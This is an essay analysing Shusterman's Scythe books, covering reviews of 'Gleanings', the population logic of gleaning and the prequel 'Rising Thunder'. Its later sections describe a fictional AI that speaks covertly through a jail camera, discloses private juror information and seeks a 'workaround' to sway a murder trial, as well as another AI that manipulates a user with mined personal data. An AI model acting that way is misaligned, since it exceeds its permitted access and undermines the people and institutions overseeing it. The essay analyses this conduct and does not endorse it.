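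The comparison with Jerico is uncomfortable for the Thunderhead. It borrowed Jerico's body only briefly, and Greyson still broke with it over that after the ships had left. Cirrus takes Jessica's body for good. Jerico was alive and had Greyson to object, but Jessica was dead, and most of the fellow believers who might have objected were in the crates beside her.

The woman herself does the most for Jessica. She joins Jessica's surname to the first name that goes with her own mind, and becomes Susan Wildblood. Susan was Curie's name before she was a scythe. In "Formidable", Faraday promised her that "the girl who you once were will wither into memory", but three centuries after her death she gives up her scythe name and goes back to the girl's. The surname may be more than a courtesy, because bodies in these books tend to keep something of their owners. Goddard starts cracking his knuckles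 as Tyger used to, and Raj's hands still have a massage therapist's touch after his memories have been replaced. Susan may also turn out to have habits she can't explain.

She decides to open a restaurant. Then she walks out into lavender light, the colour of the robe she used to wear, and strangers applaud.

SuperSummary notes that Prosperus has "no death by design". This is workable for now because the planet is almost empty. But the settlers are presumably as immortal as people on Earth were before the plagues, so their numbers will only grow. At 2% a year, a thousand people would become ten billion in a little over eight hundred years. Cirrus would then face the problem that led the Thunderhead to accept the scythes, and it could not ask the other Cirri how they had handled it for more than another five centuries.

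## How Gleanings was received, and the 2026 prequel Rising Thunder

### Reviews and readers

The trade reviews of *Gleanings* were good, though two of the three preferred stories without much AI in them. Kirkus Reviews thought the writing was at its best "when it moves away from the larger Scythe-Thunderhead politics" and turns to people, art and love in a world without natural death. It singled out "The Mortal Canvas" and "Meet Cute and Die". In October 2022, Publishers Weekly gave its highest praise to stories that are playful about the rules of the series, listing "Meet Cute and Die", "Never Work with Animals", "Perchance to Glean" and "The Persistence of Memory". The Thunderhead has no major part in any of these five stories.

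School Library Journal had different favourites, singling out "A Martian Minute" and "A Dark Curtain Rises" for their twists and also praising "A Death of Many Colors" and "The Persistence of Memory". The Thunderhead or a Cirrus appears in three of those four, but the reviewer admired the first two for the new light they shed on familiar characters (Goddard and Curie). None of the three reviewers picked "Cirri", the only story in which an AI talks mainly about itself.

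The Bookish Elf, which gave the collection four stars out of five in August 2026, tells readers to skip it if they wanted more of the Thunderhead's inner life, because "there is one story of it here, and no more". That count excludes "A Death of Many Colors", which the Thunderhead also narrates, though mostly about Dax and his neighbours. The review also complains that Goddard's origin story diminishes him, and that he was more frightening as a persuasive argument than as a boy whose father said no.

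The complaint has some merit, but "A Martian Minute" does answer a question Shusterman had raised. In BookPage's *Moral questions in Shusterman's utopia* (2016), he called Goddard a cancer on the scythedom and said he was interested in how such a thing "can grow unchecked and undetected". The story traces the start of that growth to Goddard's boyhood, when he was still an ordinary citizen under the Thunderhead's care.

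Ordinary readers liked the book too. By 2026 about 25,800 people had rated it on Goodreads. About 73% gave it four or five stars and 4% gave it one or two, for an average of just under 4. Robin, who reviewed it there three days after publication, felt sorry for the Thunderhead in "A Martian Minute" because its rules left it powerless. This reading is generous, since those rules protected Xenocrates and not the boy working for him. Another reader, Shawna Finnigan, gave "Cirri" two stars in 2024, her lowest mark for any story, and found it bland and short of emotion. She had been wary of "A Dark Curtain Rises" because she knew Cirrus was in it, but she gave it four. In May 2025 Arezoo Moghaddas, writing in Persian, apologized and posted a link to the passages removed by censorship, which would have filled seven or eight blog posts.

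Her Campus, a student-written magazine, called *Gleanings* a New York Times and USA Today bestseller when it interviewed Shusterman during his book tour. The publisher's blurb mentions *Scythe*'s Printz Honor but no prize for *Gleanings*.

Reviewers have disagreed about whether the Thunderhead's world is a utopia or a dystopia. Kirkus calls it a utopia that human nature keeps imperfect, and School Library Journal calls it dystopian. Publishers Weekly's review of the first novel, *Scythe*, combines both views, describing the Thunderhead's government as "benevolent totalitarian rule". Shusterman told BookPage that he meant a true utopia and not a dystopia in disguise.

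### What the classroom guide asks

Rose Brock's reading guide for Simon & Schuster, written for pupils, is more sceptical of the Thunderhead than most of the reviews. Brock asks whether the Thunderhead is an ideal candidate to tell these stories, and what a reader gains from an outsider's account that a scythe's own would not give. She also asks how the Thunderhead keeps unsavories from doing real damage and whether being one has any benefits. In one exercise, pupils write to the Thunderhead about whether making its "children" was in humanity's interest, or write as the Thunderhead and try to convince a doubter. In another, they study a real utopian community in the United States and explain why it failed.

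The second version of the letter is the harder assignment because the pupil has to find reasons that would satisfy someone who doesn't already trust the writer. The Thunderhead seldom has to do that in the books, since most people there have trusted it since childhood. The families in "A Death of Many Colors" don't trust it, and they never change their minds.

One question in the guide is oddly uncritical of the Scythedom. Pupils are asked why it is important for Scythe Sojourner Truth to silence people who spread falsehoods about the Scythedom. She does this by dropping a seventeen-year-old from the sky, so a pupil might reasonably ask first whether it is important.

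### Why nobody limits births

The most common objection to the series is to the killing itself. A reader called Balseraph raised it in a comment under Reactor's *Revealing Rising Thunder by Neal Shusterman* (2026), which presented the cover and a chapter of the prequel. Balseraph thinks the series' premise is one of the worst ever written, because a society that has conquered death sends psychopaths out to murder people when it could be "regulating birth rates". Balseraph read all the books hoping to learn that Shusterman intended a dystopia, but found no sign that he did.

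Justin Barisich, who interviewed Shusterman for BookPage, had asked him about this ten years earlier. Shusterman replied that people in a perfect world should be free to decide how many children they have. He had tried to imagine a society where people could do whatever they liked unless it limited someone else's freedom. But when nobody dies of old age, large families do limit other people's freedom, because scythes kill strangers to keep the population down.

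In the books, the Thunderhead believes that creating life and taking it are the "only two perfect acts", a phrase from the second novel that SuperSummary quotes. It leaves both to human beings so that they won't come to fear and resent it. Human beings limit lives through an order with quotas and commandments, but nobody limits births. A human council could have limited births while the Thunderhead stayed out of it, as it does with gleaning.

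The Thunderhead could have slowed population growth as much as the scythes do with a small cut in births. SuperSummary gives the novel's figures as 12,187 scythes who each glean five people a week, or about 3.2 million deaths a year. LitCharts, summarising Scythe Curie's journal in the first novel, puts the total at about five million. If the population is ten billion or more, even the higher figure means that scythes kill at most one person in two thousand each year. The world today has roughly 130 million births a year. If the people of the novels have children at a similar rate, a 4% drop in births would have the same effect on growth as the scythes.

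The Thunderhead could probably bring that about without forbidding anything. People who can reset their bodies to twenty-five have no biological clock, so it could encourage them to wait. It already plans around human psychology, for example by designing queues for people who need something to hate.

The Thunderhead also knows that gleaning isn't working. It says that the scythes' job is only to smooth the edges of population growth, and it expects humanity to reach the maximum that the Earth can sustain in less than a century. Scythes kill far too few people to solve the problem that is supposed to justify them, and nobody in the books wants them to kill enough. SuperSummary's figure for stopping growth altogether, 394,429 scythes each killing a hundred people a day, can't be right, since it comes to about fourteen billion deaths a year in a world of ten billion.

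A better defence is that gleaning was always meant mainly to give life meaning, rather than to limit the population. The Thunderhead says in the second novel that "Death must exist for life to have meaning," and limiting births would not serve that purpose. "The Mortal Canvas" lends this some support by depicting art that only the fear of death could produce. But if this is the real reason, overpopulation is largely a pretext. It would also be much harder to tell a bereaved sister such as Kila that her brother died to give other people's lives meaning than that he died to prevent overpopulation.

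Shusterman compares gleaning with death as it is now, and told Her Campus that a scythedom without corrupt members would be noble and "far more humane than death currently is". Gleaning does compare well on numbers and on suffering, since about one person in 130 now dies each year, many after a long illness, and a decent scythe kills quickly. Balseraph, however, compares gleaning with having fewer children, which Shusterman's answer doesn't address. Shusterman seems to have decided early on that somebody would have to do the killing. In a 2025 interview with The Arts Unit, an arts programme for schools in New South Wales, he recalled looking for the "least dystopian way" to do it and arriving at "the Jedi of death".

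Balseraph dislikes the trilogy's eventual solution, Faraday's plagues, just as much. The plagues kill 5% of humanity every twenty years, an average of one person in four hundred each year, which is at least five times the rate of gleaning.

### The world before the Thunderhead

*Rising Thunder*, published on 1 December 2026, is set before anyone had made these choices. It is the first book of the First Blades trilogy. In *An interview with Neal Schusterman*, Janczarek reports that Shusterman described it as a prequel about the founding scythes "when they were teenagers" and about the Thunderhead before it had that name.

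The prequel, *Rising Thunder*, leads up to December 2042, the date that schoolchildren in the Scythe novels learn as the end of the Age of Mortality. Death is starting to look optional, and companies run "Twi-life centers" that store people who are nearly dead. The description from the American publisher, Simon Teen, also mentions a movement of eco-nihilists who destroy the icons of civilization and threaten to end the human race. A few teenagers from different countries argue about the future in an obscure chatroom, unaware of how much will depend on them.

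Curtis (2026) introduces seven young people from the prequel in *Rising Thunder (First Blades #1)*, a review for the website Forever Young Adult. Billy is a blacksmith who is at first comic relief, and Renz has destroyed something that the review leaves unnamed. The others are Annika, Aziz, Marty, Drü and Lizzie. According to Curtis, the earlier books either feature or quote all the main characters. Most of the seven presumably become founding scythes. Shusterman wrote in a note for Reactor that there are thirteen founders, then added, "Or are there?"

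A prequel could also clear up who decided that humans should do the killing. The first novel says only that it "was decided". Sonderbooks, in a starred review of *Gleanings*, says humans made the decision. But Shusterman told BookPage that the Thunderhead "in its wisdom" realised that mortality was the one thing it should not control, and he called the arrangement the "separation of scythe and state".

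### The Overcast and Lizzie Manus

Chapter 9, which Reactor published in April 2026, brings the young AI together with a girl who has already killed people. Lizzie Manus, who is English, is on trial in the United States for killing patients in Twi-life centers, acts she calls releases. Some of the patients had decayed so badly that the centers had to wrap them in bandages to hold their flesh together. The prosecution shows the jury earlier photographs of the patients smiling and argues that the decision was not hers to make. Angry mobs gather outside the court, as do her fanatical followers. She faces life without parole, and since scientists expect immortality within a few years, she wonders whether that would mean prison forever.

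As Lizzie is falling asleep in her cell, a voice from the security camera's speaker says that it would like to know her reasoning. She suspects a trick by the prosecution and refuses to answer. The voice asks whether she would explain herself after an acquittal, when the rule against double jeopardy would prevent a second trial, and she says maybe. It then tells her that eleven jurors have already decided she is guilty and that the twelfth is easily led.

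It also says it has witnessed each of her releases and found them compassionate. When she accuses it of lying, it admits that it didn't see them but says it has "access to everything that has been seen", which it considers much the same. She tests it by asking what she had for lunch on the day of her arrest. The voice correctly answers that she had French onion soup in a bread bowl, without the cheese because she dislikes melted cheese, which it says is also why she dislikes pizza. Lizzie wants to run but has nowhere to go.

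The voice cannot remember its name or its earliest days, though it thinks it may know who created it. It says it was once a gathering mist and has lately felt like a blanket cast over the world, so Lizzie may call it the Overcast. She offers to answer its question if it gets her acquitted. It replies that tampering with a jury would be illegal: "And I do not break the law." She says that it won't get its answer, then. After a long pause, it says there may be a legal "workaround" and wishes her pleasant dreams.

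The young Overcast is already looking for loopholes like the one the Thunderhead uses in the trilogy, when it blacks out a city to send Greyson a sign that its law does not forbid. The Overcast has less of an excuse, because the Thunderhead is trying to comfort a boy it loves. The Overcast never says that Lizzie ought to go free. It is willing to look for a way to change the outcome of her murder trial because she has made that her condition for answering its question.

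The laws are also different. The Thunderhead mostly keeps laws that it wrote or agreed to, but in this chapter human legislatures still make the laws, and the Overcast has had no say in them. It does respect those laws, since it rejects the obvious method at once, but it is rather selective. It speaks through a jail's equipment without telling the guards, lowers its voice so that the prisoner next door won't overhear, and gives a defendant private information about her jurors. A human who did all that would probably face charges. Perhaps the statutes of the 2040s don't mention AIs, or perhaps the Overcast applies its rule only to larger crimes.

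The Thunderhead's millions of cameras began as ordinary surveillance set up by people, not by the Overcast. By the time the Overcast speaks to Lizzie, cameras already fill public places, and she assumes that someone can watch her anywhere until she reaches her front door, and maybe after that.

The Thunderhead wants to understand why a person might kill out of compassion. Nobody in the first novel can prove that it has a conscience, and here, before there are any scythes, it is trying to learn how someone else's conscience works. If Lizzie does become one of the founders, the Thunderhead will have learned about killing from a future scythe, and the treaty will later forbid it from talking to scythes.

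### Securus and the rival AI

The Overcast has an opponent in *Rising Thunder*. In his note, Shusterman promises the debut of the Thunderhead's nemesis and scenes in which "the two AIs struggle for dominance". The American publisher calls them diametrically opposed, though both set out to "optimize, stabilize, and protect", each with its own idea of what those words mean. Walker Books' British description omits "diametrically opposed" but keeps the rest. On this account, the nemesis is also trying to protect humanity, and the two AIs fight over what that involves.

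The most likely candidate is an AI called Securus, which appears in a passage that Curtis quotes. When it makes an insightful remark to a character named Selena, she thinks of replying "Well observed". People in the 2040s say this to an AI instead of "thank you", because billions of thank-yous had been using up the output of entire power plants. Then she realises that she never told Securus her brother's name. It had taken the name from public records and slipped it into the conversation, and she holds back the compliment because of this "micro-guile".

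Neither publisher names the rival, and Curtis does not identify Securus as the Overcast's enemy, so identifying Securus as the rival is a guess, though a fairly good one. Securus is well known and in general use, while nobody has heard of the Overcast, and a book about two great AIs is unlikely to include such a careful scene about a third. The name also fits, since *securus* is Latin for "free from care", which can mean either safe or careless. However, the Overcast has forgotten its original name, so it could turn out to be related to Securus in some way.

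Judging only from these two scenes, the Overcast and Securus seem to handle what they know differently. The Overcast frightens Lizzie by telling her that it has been watching her. Securus mentions what it knows as if making ordinary conversation, which leaves Selena less alarmed than Lizzie but also less trusting.

The rival AI changes Shusterman's story about AI. In 2016 he told BookPage that he was tired of cautionary tales and wanted to write about an AI that turns out to be "the best thing we've ever created". He added that people find something so opaque hard to trust, yet trust their technology a little too much. He told Bustle that AI would probably reflect both the best and the worst of us. In the trilogy, the Thunderhead reflects the best of us, while the worst is mostly found in the scythes. *Rising Thunder* has an AI on each side, so the Thunderhead's rule no longer looks like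 the natural result of the cloud becoming self-aware. The Thunderhead had to win, and another AI with similar aims could have won instead. Shusterman says that as he was writing these scenes, they "felt eerily resonant with AI issues of today".

Curtis's review, which appeared three days after the novel, is favourable. She finds the AI products of 2026 fake, unhelpful and sometimes dangerous, but she calls the AI in the book fascinating, particularly for readers who know what becomes of this world. She thinks Shusterman clearly has opinions about the technology but rarely preaches them. She also describes those who worry that society will burn itself out once it has nothing left to fear, and notes that "most of them" are human. This suggests that, even before scythes exist, at least one AI thinks people need something to fear.
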